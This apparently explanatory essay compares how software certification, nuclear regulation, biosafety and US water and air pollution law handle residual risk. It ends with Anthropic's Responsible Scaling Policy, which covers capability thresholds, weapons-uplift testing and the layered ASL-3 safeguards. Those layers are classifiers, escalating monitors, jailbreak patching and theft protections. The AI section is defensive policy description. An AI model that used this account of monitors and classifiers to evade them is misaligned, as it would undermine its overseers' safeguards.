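Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use the formula to explain why aviation requires more correctness checks where it permits fewer failures. They say the extra work raises p. If the certifier can put p above 0.99, or at whatever figure counts as "not expected to occur", the software appears to meet the requirement for the whole life of the aircraft type. Rushby and colleagues consider this the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in practice, and proposed experiments to test whether the numbers are plausible and whether certifiers accept the reasoning.

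A high p is not enough, because the program may still be faulty. If p is 0.9 and a faulty program would bring down one flight in a hundred, the chance of losing the first flight is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The certifier also needs evidence that q is low, which test flights can provide.

### Adding experience

Nobody knows what value of q to assume, but Strigini and Povyakalo show that it is possible to use the worst one. If q were high, the program would probably have failed already, and if q were very low, it would probably not fail soon. The value that makes the forecast worst lies in between. With p at 0.9 and 1,000 clean flights so far, the worst value for predicting the next 1,000 flights is about one failure in 1,400. Their formula gives these minimum chances of avoiding failure:

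| Starting value of p | Over a period as long as the clean record | Over a period ten times as long | Over any period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% |

An aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime but only a thousand test flights before certification. Rushby and colleagues argue that a certifier can start by predicting perhaps six months of flights by a small fleet, rather than the whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. They call this "bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes more recent work that applies the idea to self-driving cars by tying each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction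 from the driving so far.

The percentages in the table still leave a serious risk if the failure is a crash. When p is 0.9, the chance of at least one catastrophe caused by the software over a period ten times as long as the record could be as high as 7 per cent. When p is 0.99, it could still be as high as 0.7 per cent. Bootstrapping limits how many people are exposed while there is little evidence, but those on the early flights still bear the risk that the software is faulty.

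The method also works only if the program has never failed, because a single failure reduces the probability that it was fault-free to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as an advantage, since airlines and regulators normally do lose confidence in a supposedly faultless product when it fails, and a corrected version starts again with a new p. An assessor can instead accept the failure and estimate a failure rate, but that requires extensive testing. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), once testers have seen a few failures, cautious assumptions can require roughly ten times as many demands as a conventional statistical model.

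A failure-free record can also mislead because successive demands may not be independent. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that counts its own runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter overflows. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, recalculated the assessment of a nuclear protection system with varying amounts of doubt about independence. They found that assuming independence outright can make the result extremely optimistic.

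Daniels and Tudor conclude from such examples that most statistical models of software failure are flawed, and they would rely on mathematical proof where it is feasible. Their examples show that a constant failure rate can describe a program badly, but not that probability is useless here. An assessor who doesn't know about the counter is still uncertain about when the program will fail, and Salako and Zhao's method allows for some of that uncertainty.

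### Where the probability comes from

The formula turns confidence in a program into a forecast, but someone must first put a number on that confidence. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers, for example, how many of 100 systems that met all seven objectives in one part of DO-178C would ever fail because of a flaw in their detailed requirements. The alternative is to count how many such systems have been in use without ever failing in that way. They acknowledge weaknesses in both approaches. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that weather forecasters get daily feedback, while certifiers seldom get the feedback that would teach them to judge such probabilities well.

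Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, treat p as a property of the development process. Of all the programs that the process could produce for a certain kind of problem, p is the fraction that would never fail. An assessor could then try to estimate p from earlier products of the same process, but a product with a long clean record may still have faults that have not shown up yet.

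The difficulty is easy to see with two invented processes. In the first, 90 per cent of programs are fault-free and the rest fail early in service. In the second, only half are fault-free, but the others have such rare faults that none shows up for decades. Suppose ten products of one process all have clean records:

- chance of ten clean records from the first process: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%
- chance of ten clean records from the second: nearly 100%

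The records favour the second process by almost three to one, although its products are much more likely to contain faults. Zhao and colleagues found similar cases in their own model, where apparently good news about earlier products reduced confidence that the next one would be fault-free. To get useful results, an assessor must also state beliefs about how often the process produces faulty but reliable programs. The full method has seven such inputs, which the researchers concede are hard to supply.

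Defect counts provide a rough check on how high p could be. The best results Ladkin knew of in 2005 came from the British company Praxis, which recorded 0.04 defects per thousand lines in a smart card project of 100,000 lines, or about four defects in the whole program. If defects occur independently at that rate, the chance that a program has none drops below 99 per cent at about 250 lines and below 90 per cent at about 2,600 lines.

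But p concerns only faults that can cause the failure in question. If one defect in a hundred can cause it, the 90 per cent figure applies to a program of about 260,000 lines. Defects also tend to cluster, as Daniels and Tudor point out, so more programs have none. The value of p therefore depends heavily on the share of defects that can cause the failure, and a safeguard level does not specify that share.

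### The record of aircraft software

Aviation has the best service record of any industry that relies on software levels. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years, no accident that destroyed an aircraft in passenger service has been attributed to DO-178B or DO-178C software failing to implement its requirements correctly. When they wrote, the world's airlines had about 27,000 jets. If that many jets had each flown 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the total would be 2.4 billion hours, and the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of such accidents would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

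That is close to aviation's target, but the calculation is generous. The fleet was smaller in earlier years, and many aircraft had little software or software that predated DO-178B. The figure is also an average over thousands of programs, so a new program could be much worse.

The record also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements. An Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in 1993, partly because the software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main wheels had weight on them. Another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo in 2007. Its software deployed reverse thrust only when both engines' thrust levers were at idle or reverse, and the pilot had left one in another position. Daniels and Tudor put the 737 MAX crashes in the same group.

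Rushby arrived at a much worse figure even before those crashes. He counted one accident with serious injuries and several incidents that involved software, nearly all of which resulted from faulty requirements. The software in those events had flown far less than a billion hours, so he thought the overall failure rate of recent aircraft software might be about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. He then estimated p for level A by working backwards. Aircraft also undergo a huge amount of testing as complete systems, which might show that even faulty software fails less than once in a thousand. On those figures, level A would leave about one chance in 10,000 that the software is faulty:

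10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

Rushby offers this only as a possibility. The 10⁻⁴ is the value that makes the product match the record, so it isn't evidence that level A achieves it.

It is also hard to tell how much of the record is due to the objectives. Aircraft makers change their designs slowly, investigators study every accident, and the few companies involved have long experience. Rushby thinks these conditions may account for part of the success, and he worried that outsourcing was eroding them. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the safety argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. They found that the argument relies fundamentally on sound system requirements and a separate safety process, and that its reasons for drawing conclusions from the evidence are hard to discern.

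The absence of crashes does not show that level A software is better than level C software. Engineers use level C only where a failure would not be catastrophic, so level C software could fail often without causing a crash. Comparing the two would require the makers' defect records, which Rushby notes they do not publish. Daniels and Tudor report a 2018 trial of checking methods on car software, in which people and two automated tools each found all 48 planted errors. A tool from Tudor's company was 60 to 80 per cent faster and found one further error. Because every method found all the planted errors, the trial mainly compared speed.

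The case for ranking the levels therefore rests mostly on what they require. Level A requires more checks than level B, and B more than C, so a given program should have no more faults when held to a higher level. This does not show that an actual level A program fails less often than an actual level C program, because the level A program may be ten times as large or have a much harder job. The aviation record does not measure how much difference one level makes.

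### Limits on claims in the nuclear industry

According to Rushby, aircraft certification in effect assumes that faulty software will fail and relies on showing that it has no faults. Nuclear assessors instead assume that the software is faulty and use random testing to show that it fails less than about once in 1,000 demands, the same figure the Sizewell B assessors reached.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also limits how low a failure rate a plant may claim. Its *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) treat one common-cause failure in 100,000 demands as about the best figure anyone could support for a simple system, and call for worse figures, such as one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, for complex or novel systems. The regulator presents the limit as its own judgement of what current data and analysis can support. A better process may justify a figure closer to the limit, but not beyond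 it.

Zhao and colleagues mention a far more ambitious claim of one failure in a billion demands for the combined safety control systems of the European Pressurised Reactor in Britain. A figure that low relies on the separate systems failing independently.

Using the probability that one system is free of faults gets round this for some pairs of systems. Suppose a complex main channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and a very simple backup has a 1 in 100 chance of containing any fault. The pair's chance of failing on a demand is then at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, even if a faulty backup would fail every time the main channel does. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup contains a fault is settled before any demand arrives. Burns and Littlewood apply this to software that must meet deadlines in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*.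 Their main channel has the full set of features, while the backup does only the critical work and is simple enough to analyse mathematically.

An assessor who is 95 per cent confident in each of the two figures can be at least 90 per cent confident in the product, because the two 5 per cent doubts add up to at most 10 per cent. Rushby describes a similar reduction in testing for a single channel. If regulators accepted that good development leaves at most a one in ten chance of faults, testing would need to show a failure rate of at most one in 100 demands instead of one in 1,000. At 99 per cent confidence, this cuts the test from about 4,600 demands without a failure to about 460.

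### Infections in laboratories

Biosafety levels also have a long record, but it consists mainly of infection counts. In *Laboratory-associated infections* (1976), Pike collected 3,921 cases and could link fewer than a fifth to a known accident. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2024), Blacksell and colleagues found published reports of 309 infected people, eight of whom died.

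Neither count gives a failure rate, because that would require knowing how many people worked at each biosafety level and for how long. Many infections also go unreported. The difference between the two totals doesn't measure the effect of modern containment either, because the surveys covered different periods and collected cases in different ways.

Individual safeguards are easier to measure. The filters in safety cabinets, for instance, remove at least 99.97 per cent of particles 0.3 micrometres across, and laboratories test them regularly. But a worker can still drop a flask outside the cabinet or stick a needle into a finger, so the filter's performance does not give the infection rate for the whole laboratory. In most of Pike's cases, nobody could identify what had gone wrong, so nobody could work out which safeguard would have prevented the infection.

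Comparing infection rates between levels would be misleading even with complete data. Level 3 laboratories handle more dangerous microbes than level 2 ones, so a higher infection rate at level 3 would not show that its safeguards were worse. A fair test would compare the same work with the same microbe under both sets of safeguards, but no laboratory would deliberately expose its staff to a dangerous microbe under the weaker set.

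### What a measurement can reveal

Following a standard can also lead engineers to improve the wrong part of a system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives a simple example. A system fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if a software component A and its mechanical backup B both fail. The failure rate is 10⁻² for B and 10⁻⁵ for C. Analysts who have no rate for the software often enter an implausibly low one, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the pair seem perfect and C the only part worth improving. Suppose tests can support only 10⁻² for the software:

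- A and B together: 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴
- C: 10⁻⁵
- total: 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

Making A or B ten times as reliable would reduce the total by about 82 per cent, compared with only about 8 per cent for C. Ashmore, who works at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that this matters under the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, because an operator can't show that it has done so if it has put its effort into the wrong component. An estimate within a factor of ten would be enough to avoid this mistake.

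Such estimates sometimes take little computing time. Ashmore's team tested a control program already in use, at 320 cases per second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings has 2²⁷ possible inputs, or about 134 million. At that rate, 32 cores could test them all in less than four hours. This works only if the program's output depends solely on the current input and someone supplies a reliable way to check the answers. Many programs can't meet these conditions, so a general standard is unlikely to require the measurement. A developer who does only what the standard requires will then not make the measurement, even where it is easy.

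Some systems can be safe without a good estimate of the software's failure rate. Bishop (2016), in *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, argues that the initial rate matters little in the long run if there are few dangerous faults, engineers usually fix each one after it appears, and a fallback normally prevents a disaster in the meantime. Suppose a program has five dangerous faults, engineers have a 90 per cent chance of fixing a fault each time it appears, and the fallback fails once in 1,000 times. On average, the faults will cause at most about 5.6 failures and 0.006 disasters over the life of the fleet, whether they appear in the first month or the twentieth year. The argument holds only if the fallback works and the organisation can repair every copy before the same fault appears again.

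## What limits the total when every source meets its own standard

Even if a safeguard level did guarantee a known failure rate, a regulator could not work out the total risk without also knowing how many sources there are:

total risk = number of sources × residual risk of each

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the required safeguards are in place. If it differs between sources, the regulator adds up the separate figures. Unlike the calculations for redundant parts, this sum of expected frequencies doesn't assume independence, so it is correct even when sources tend to fail together.

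A regulator can use the formula without knowing the failure rates. Doubling the number of similar sources doubles the total, and each source's failure rate would have to halve to cancel the increase. But a rule that only prescribes safeguards for each source doesn't limit the number of sources or how much each one does.

Pollution is the easiest case to follow because inspectors can measure it. Suppose a river can safely take 60 kg of a pollutant a day, and each plant along it discharges 5 kg a day after fitting the required equipment:

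- twelve plants: 12 × 5 = 60 kg, exactly the limit
- thirteen plants: 13 × 5 = 65 kg, which is 5 kg over

The newest plant has the same equipment as the others, and an inspector who visited all thirteen would find no violations. The river can also exceed its limit without a new plant. If the equipment removes a fixed percentage of the pollutant and the original twelve plants each increase production by 10 per cent, they will discharge 66 kg.

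### Care and activity

The same gap exists in accident law, where economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, which they call the activity level. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared two rules about who pays for accidents. Under negligence, people who cause harm pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. Shavell showed that negligence can lead people to take the right amount of care but still do too much of the risky activity, because they don't pay for the harm they cause despite taking care.

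Suppose a delivery firm can spend $4 a trip on careful driving, which cuts the expected harm to other people from $20 to $10 a trip. The firm has four possible trips, worth $50, $30, $15 and $5 to it. Under negligence, it takes care and owes nothing for accidents, so each trip costs it $4 and all four are worth making, even though the fourth gains it only $1 and causes $10 of expected harm to other people. Under strict liability, the firm also pays for the harm, so each trip costs it $14 on average and it makes only the first three.

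The cost of care discourages some activity, since the firm would not make a trip worth $3. But the firm ignores the remaining $10 of expected harm, and it would still ignore the remaining harm if it were made to drive more carefully.

*Negligence and Insufficient Activity* observes that courts ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether the driver's mileage was socially desirable. In principle, they could also ask whether each trip was worth its risk. *Sharing Residual Liability* points out that someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000.

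A technology-based standard is set by what good available equipment or practice achieves, rather than by the harm that remains. If a plant owes nothing for its remaining pollution, the standard has the same effect as a negligence rule. A regulator could charge for every kilogram discharged, so that each plant took the remaining harm into account, or it could cap the total. American water law caps the total, but only after requiring the equipment.

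### Water: equipment first, then a cap

Before 1972, American regulators first checked whether a river met its water standard. If it didn't, they had to work out which dischargers were responsible, a task the Supreme Court has compared to trying to "unscramble the polluted eggs", according to the National Law Review. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory or sewage works that discharges through a pipe into a river needs a permit with technology-based limits, even if the river is clean.

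The permit writer then checks whether those limits are enough. The federal rule, 40 CFR 122.44, which appears in eCFR's *Establishing limitations, standards, and other permit conditions*, calls for stricter conditions where they are necessary to meet the state's water quality standards. If the river would still fail its standard, the state must calculate a total maximum daily load (TMDL), the most of a pollutant that the water can receive and still meet the standard. The state divides it into three parts:

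TMDL = wasteload allocations + load allocations + margin of safety

Wasteload allocations are the shares for sources that need permits, such as factories and sewage works. Load allocations cover everything else, including most farm runoff and pollution from natural sources. The TMDL caps a pollutant, and dividing it among these sources is like dividing a risk target, except that the shares are measured in kilograms instead of failures.

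Suppose the state keeps 6 kg of the river's 60 kg as a margin of safety and expects 12 kg from farms. That leaves 42 kg for the twelve plants, or 3.5 kg each if the state divides it equally. Equipment that lets 5 kg a day through is no longer enough, so the plants have to treat their waste further or produce less.

A thirteenth plant would reduce the equal share to about 3.2 kg. The state can't permit the plant and leave the other shares unchanged, because a companion rule, 40 CFR 122.4(i), bars a permit for a new source whose discharge would contribute to a violation of the standard. Where a TMDL exists, the applicant has to show that enough of the load remains for it and that existing dischargers are on schedules to comply. The cap therefore limits the number of sources as well as the discharge from each.

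Water pollution meets the requirements for numerical apportionment unusually well. Scientists can estimate how much of a pollutant the river can take, officials can count the pipes, and the total is the sum of the discharges. Permit holders have to measure each pollutant their permit limits and report the results at least once a year. Farms are the weak point, because the Act doesn't require permits for most of their runoff. In the example, if the farms release 20 kg instead of the expected 12, the total will be 62 kg even if every plant keeps to its share.

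### Air toxics: best performers first, then a check on risk

Congress took longer to put equipment requirements first for toxic air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to identify hazardous air pollutants and set limits that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". Many of these pollutants cause cancer, and scientists often could not identify a dose low enough to be harmless. Taken literally, the law seemed to require zero emissions, which would have closed whole industries. The EPA was reluctant to list pollutants on those terms, and its listings led to long disputes about the evidence. By 1990 it had set limits for only seven pollutants.

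In the 1990 amendments, Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to base its first standards on technology. The EPA sorts large emitters into categories, such as oil refineries, and sets a standard for each. Existing plants must do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12 per cent in their category, or of the best five plants if the category has fewer than 30. New plants must match the best-controlled similar plant.

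In a category of 50 plants, the best 12 per cent are six plants. If they emit 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 grams per tonne of product, the average is 3 grams, and a plant that emits 10 grams has to cut its emissions by 70 per cent. The EPA may demand more after considering the cost, but it can't demand less. It can calculate this minimum from emissions data, without knowing how many people the pollutant harms. By the mid-2000s, it had issued just under a hundred such standards, covering more than 150 categories.

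A standard in grams per tonne does not limit how many tonnes a plant makes or how many plants operate. It also reflects what the best plants already do, which may not be safe enough for the people living nearby. Congress therefore required the EPA to review the remaining risk within eight years of setting each standard. If the person most exposed to a source in the category still has a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more from its emissions, the EPA must decide what further limits would provide an ample margin of safety. Separately, it must consider every eight years whether the technology has improved.

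A risk of one in a million triggers further action but is not the limit. The EPA generally treats a risk of up to about 100 in a million as acceptable, then considers whether further cuts are worth their cost. A federal appeals court accepted this approach in 2008. These risks are also estimates. The EPA models how much of a pollutant people breathe and multiplies by an estimate of how strongly it causes cancer, because nobody could distinguish one extra case in a million from all the others.

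The review doesn't cap the total risk, because the EPA decides category by category. Suppose three neighbouring plants, each in a different category, each add 60 in a million to the same person's cancer risk. Each plant is below 100 in a million, but together they add 180 in a million. The EPA can consider other sources when judging what is acceptable, but the standards for the three categories do not limit the sum. The 1990 law put standards in place for far more pollutants than the old law had and postponed the hardest estimates until after plants had fitted the equipment, but it did not limit the total risk in each neighbourhood.

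### Stormwater: a numerical share and a list of practices

Rain washes oil, metals, fertiliser and bacteria off streets and roofs into storm drains, which often empty into rivers without treatment. Congress brought these drains into the permit system in 1987 by adding section 402(p) to the Clean Water Act, as the State Water Board's *Fact Sheet* (2026) for a proposed California permit explains. Cities must reduce the pollutants "to the maximum extent practicable", which is a standard of effort. The permitting agency may also add provisions it considers appropriate.

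If the river has a TMDL, the city's drains also get a wasteload allocation, a numerical share of the cap. But the permit doesn't have to include that number as a limit on the discharge. Under 40 CFR 122.44(k), it can instead require "best management practices", such as street sweeping, settling ponds or inspections of building sites. The rule allows this where numerical limits are infeasible, and for stormwater even where they are feasible. Any limits meant to protect water quality must still be consistent with the assumptions and requirements behind the city's allocation.

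This combination is the closest legal match to prescribing safeguards when nobody can measure failure rates. The regulator knows the total and has assigned a share of it, but can't reliably work out which practices will meet that share. ELI (2016), slides from an Environmental Law Institute conference, lists several reasons: there had been little large-scale monitoring, a city's total pollution is hard to work out from the monitoring that exists, and engineers find it hard to design a pond or filter that produces a chosen concentration of a pollutant.

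For example, suppose a city's drains release 1,000 kg of phosphorus a year and its share of the cap is 700 kg. The permit requires ponds that treat 60 per cent of the runoff, and such ponds remove somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent of the phosphorus:

- ponds at their worst: 1,000 − (600 × 0.3) = 820 kg
- ponds at their best: 1,000 − (600 × 0.7) = 580 kg

The city complies with the permit by building and maintaining the ponds, but it stays within its share only if they remove at least half of the phosphorus that reaches them. Its releases also rise with the level of activity. If the ponds remove 55 per cent of that phosphorus, the city releases 670 kg. If the city then grows by 10 per cent and ponds cover the same proportion of the new runoff, it releases 737 kg and exceeds its share, even though every developer has followed the rules.

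### Three versions of the EPA's advice

Since 2002, the EPA has repeatedly changed its advice on how far the numerical share should carry over into the permit. In the agency's November 2002 memorandum, *Establishing Total Maximum Daily Load (TMDL) Wasteload Allocations (WLAs)*, Wayland and Hanlon told regulators to give permitted stormwater a numerical share of the TMDL. They expected most municipal permits to implement that share through practices, with numerical limits only in rare cases. Regulators would check the results and require more if the first practices fell short. Where data were too poor to give each city or drain its own share, regulators could assign a single share to several of them together.

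The EPA revised this advice on 12 November 2010, after eight more years of experience. According to the California Sportfishing Protection Alliance (CSPA), the new version recommended numerical limits in stormwater permits. Where these were infeasible, it called for monitoring how well the practices performed. It also recommended dividing shared stormwater allocations into separate ones and setting numerical targets for surrogates, which are quantities easier to measure than the pollutant itself.

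The revision was controversial enough that the EPA invited comments on it in March 2011, four months after issuing it (Longsworth 2011, *Comments on EPA's November 2010 Stormwater Memorandum*). CSPA joined about 40 environmental organisations in asking the EPA to keep it, and reported heavy pressure on the agency to withdraw it.

For Accotink Creek in Virginia, the EPA capped stormwater flow as a surrogate for the sediment it carries. Virginia's transport department sued, and in January 2013 a federal judge ruled that the EPA had exceeded its authority, because the Act allows it to cap pollutants and stormwater flow isn't one. The contractors' association AGC (2015) reports that the EPA did not appeal. A regulator that cannot measure a harm may therefore lack the legal authority to cap a measurable substitute.

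The third version, *Revisions to the November 22, 2002 Memorandum* (Sawyers and Best-Wong, 2014), came out on 26 November 2014. It recommended clear, specific and measurable requirements, with numerical limits where feasible. It also dropped the passage on flow, which the Water Environment Federation (WEF, 2014) thought might be a reaction to the court rulings. AGC stressed that the memorandum was only guidance and did not bind the states or the EPA's regional offices.

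All three versions kept the numerical share in the TMDL. Under the 2014 advice, a permit writer can still choose practices, but an inspector should be able to tell whether the city has carried them out. For example, the permit should say "sweep these streets every week" rather than "reduce pollution from streets." An inspector who confirms the sweeping still won't know from that how much phosphorus reaches the river.

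### What the practices have achieved

The lack of monitoring makes it hard to tell how often cities that follow their permits stay within their shares. Southern California has one of the longer records. The Santa Ana Water Board regulates storm drains in parts of Orange, Riverside and San Bernardino counties, and since 1996 its permits have included a process for improving practices step by step. If a city's runoff contributes to a violation in the river, the city reports it, proposes better practices and carries them out.

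The Santa Ana Water Board's *Response to Comments* (2026) describes this process as "underutilized and largely ineffective in protecting water quality". The board was defending a stricter permit and gave no figures to support this judgement. Cities seldom used the process to improve their practices, so the judgement does not show that the practices themselves fail. But it suggests that a promise to tighten requirements later achieves little if neither the city nor the regulator has to act on it.

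In 2015 California's state board introduced an alternative for cities that could not meet their limits immediately. A city could write a plan for its whole watershed, and carrying out the approved plan would count as compliance. The Santa Ana board's proposed permit includes such plans. The city of Riverside objected that its projects could cost about $400 million to build over 20 years, plus more than $40 million a year to run. The board replied that the estimate came from plans in the Los Angeles area and did not account for Riverside's existing facilities or cheaper measures such as street sweeping. Nobody could settle the dispute without knowing which projects Riverside needs, and that depends on how well each one would work.

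### San Francisco v. EPA

In case the listed practices are not enough, some permits also make the discharger responsible for the condition of the river, even if it has followed them all. In March 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the part of the Clean Water Act the EPA relied on does not authorise such terms.

San Francisco's sewers carry both sewage and rainwater, and in heavy storms they can overflow into the Pacific. The city's 2019 permit for its Oceanside treatment plant had many specific requirements and two general ones, both described in Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits EPA Clean Water Act Permitting Authority* (2025). The first general requirement prohibited any discharge that contributed to a violation of a water quality standard. The second prohibited discharges that created "pollution, contamination, or nuisance" as defined in California law. The city could therefore meet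 every specific requirement and still violate the permit if the water became too dirty.

The Court struck down both terms by five votes to four (SCOTUSblog, *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*). Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, called them "end-result" requirements. The Act lets the EPA impose limitations needed to meet water quality standards, and he read "limitation" as a restriction imposed from outside that specifies what the discharger must do. On that reading, a duty to achieve clean water does not qualify, because the discharger has to work out how to meet it.

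Alito also relied on the history of the Act. Congress had rejected the old system of starting with a dirty river and working backwards, and he thought end-result terms would bring it back. He pointed as well to the "permit shield", which protects dischargers that comply with their permits from penalties. With an end-result term, he argued, even a city that followed every specific instruction could "face crushing penalties" (quoted in the Daily Journal's *Supreme Court limits EPA authority over water quality standards*).

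The argument most relevant to dividing a total is the majority's objection, as reported by the Federalist Society, that the EPA's reading offered no fair way to allocate responsibility among several dischargers on one river. In the river with thirteen plants, a ban on contributing to a violation would apply to every plant once the total reached 65 kg, although each still discharged 5 kg. No plant could know beforehand how much it had to cut, because that would depend on what the other twelve did.

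San Francisco also argued more broadly that every limitation had to restrict the discharge itself, as a limit on its quantity or concentration does. Eight justices rejected this, so the EPA can still require management practices. It can also still turn a plant's share of a TMDL into a numerical limit on its discharge. But under this part of the Act, it can no longer set the total and hold each discharger responsible for it without specifying that discharger's part.

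Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by the Court's three liberal justices, dissented from the ruling on end-result terms. She thought the Act allowed them and warned that the technology-based limits might not be enough. She cited San Francisco, whose sewers had allegedly left scum and toilet paper in Mission Creek, as CBS News reported. According to The Washington Times (2025), she also warned that without such terms the EPA might find it harder to issue the permits that cities need to discharge lawfully.

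Alito answered that water quality should not suffer "if the EPA does its work", as quoted by Courthouse News. That is reasonable to expect for a factory with one pipe, where engineers can measure the discharge and calculate what the river can take, but less so for sewers and storm drains, whose discharges vary with every storm. The EPA can still list practices in a permit when it cannot tell which ones would keep the river clean, but if it chooses wrongly, nothing in the permit will make up for the error until the agency revises it. The majority had good reason to object to penalties that no discharger could predict, but its solution leaves the public with the risk that the regulator has misjudged the safeguards.

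### After the ruling

The EPA said on the day of the decision that it was reviewing the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Rejects EPA Sewage Permits in San Francisco Win* (2025). State agencies, which issue most of the permits, have since taken different approaches.

California's water boards decided that the ruling did not apply to storm drains in larger cities. Permits for those drains rest on section 402(p), the 1987 provision, while the Court interpreted section 301. The boards also claim separate authority under state law. CEAC's *SCOTUS Decision in City and County of SF v EPA* (2025), a presentation by the state's association of county engineers, told counties not to expect changes to their end-result terms unless the boards revised their guidance. CEAC thought further clarity was probably years away.

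The Santa Ana board has followed this position. Its permit, still a proposal in September 2026, would prohibit runoff that causes or contributes to a violation of water quality standards. Several cities and Orange County Coastkeeper, an environmental group, objected. Coastkeeper argued that the Court requires the regulator to determine the necessary steps and that the board had left this to the cities.

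The board replied that a city could show compliance by measuring the pollutant where its drain empties, showing that somebody else caused the violation, or carrying out an approved watershed plan. A city that volunteers for a plan would have 27 months of protection while it writes the plan and the board reviews it. A city can therefore choose between a measurable limit on its own discharge and an agreed list of steps, which it must propose itself.

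Oregon's environmental agency instead removed an end-result term, the ban on causing or contributing to violations, when it renewed a permit. An environmental group sued, arguing that this illegally weakened the permit, but in April 2026 the state's Court of Appeals sided with the agency. According to Stoel Rives' *Oregon Court of Appeals Confirms Removal of Receiving Water Limits* (2026), the renewed permit still had enforceable limits on the plant's discharges, including nutrients, and the deleted term had not been a discharge limit. The law firm sees TMDLs as the way to address rivers that remain polluted, which makes the agency that divides the total responsible for it again.

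Many older permits still include end-result terms, and private groups can sue to enforce them. In a case against the city of Sunnyvale, a federal judge in California ruled that such terms remain enforceable until the agency removes them or the appeals court changes its earlier decisions. Allen Matkins' *Did CCSF Actually Change Anything* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court's ruling therefore has little practical effect on enforcement. The firm, which defends businesses in such cases, expects further litigation and advises them to challenge the terms when their permits come up for renewal.

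## How AI frameworks tie safeguards to capability

A state that caps pollution in a river can estimate how much the river can absorb. Nobody has an equivalent figure for catastrophes caused by AI or can measure how often a given model would cause one. AI companies have instead tied their safeguards to what a model can do. A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards once a model has it. Biosafety levels similarly depend on what a microbe can do.

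Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy and its graded sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, because of its weapons threshold.

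### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force at the time, set two weapons thresholds. A model crossed the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

Anthropic had to assess a model fully if its effective compute was at least four times that of the last fully assessed model, or if six months of other improvements had accumulated. (Effective compute combines computing power with the gains from better algorithms.) The full assessment began by identifying the ways an attacker might cause harm and the skills each would take. Anthropic then tested for those skills in versions of the model without safety training, because an attacker might steal the model or trick it into ignoring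 that training. The testers needed enough resources to imitate a realistic attacker, and they had to forecast whether further work on the model would raise its scores before the next round of testing.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided what the results meant. Unless Anthropic could show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

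*System card* (2025) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, which included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, questioning by experts, long virology tasks, and attempts to get past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could give the kind of help described in the threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. The activation is therefore evidence that the tests no longer gave enough reassurance, but only weak evidence about how dangerous the model was.

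### What ASL-3 required

ASL-3 has one standard for misuse and another for theft. To meet the misuse standard, Anthropic had to map the likely threats, build several layers of defence, fix weaknesses quickly and monitor the results. It also had to show, by having people attack the system, that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous help.

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still has the plan for these layers that it published in October 2024:

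- access controls suited to the type of user
- classifiers, which are separate models that check prompts and replies as they are written and can block them
- slower monitoring, in which a small model passes anything suspicious to a larger one
- a procedure for finding new jailbreaks (tricks that get round the safeguards) and patching them

The security standard covered theft of the model's weights by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but not by state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its staff.

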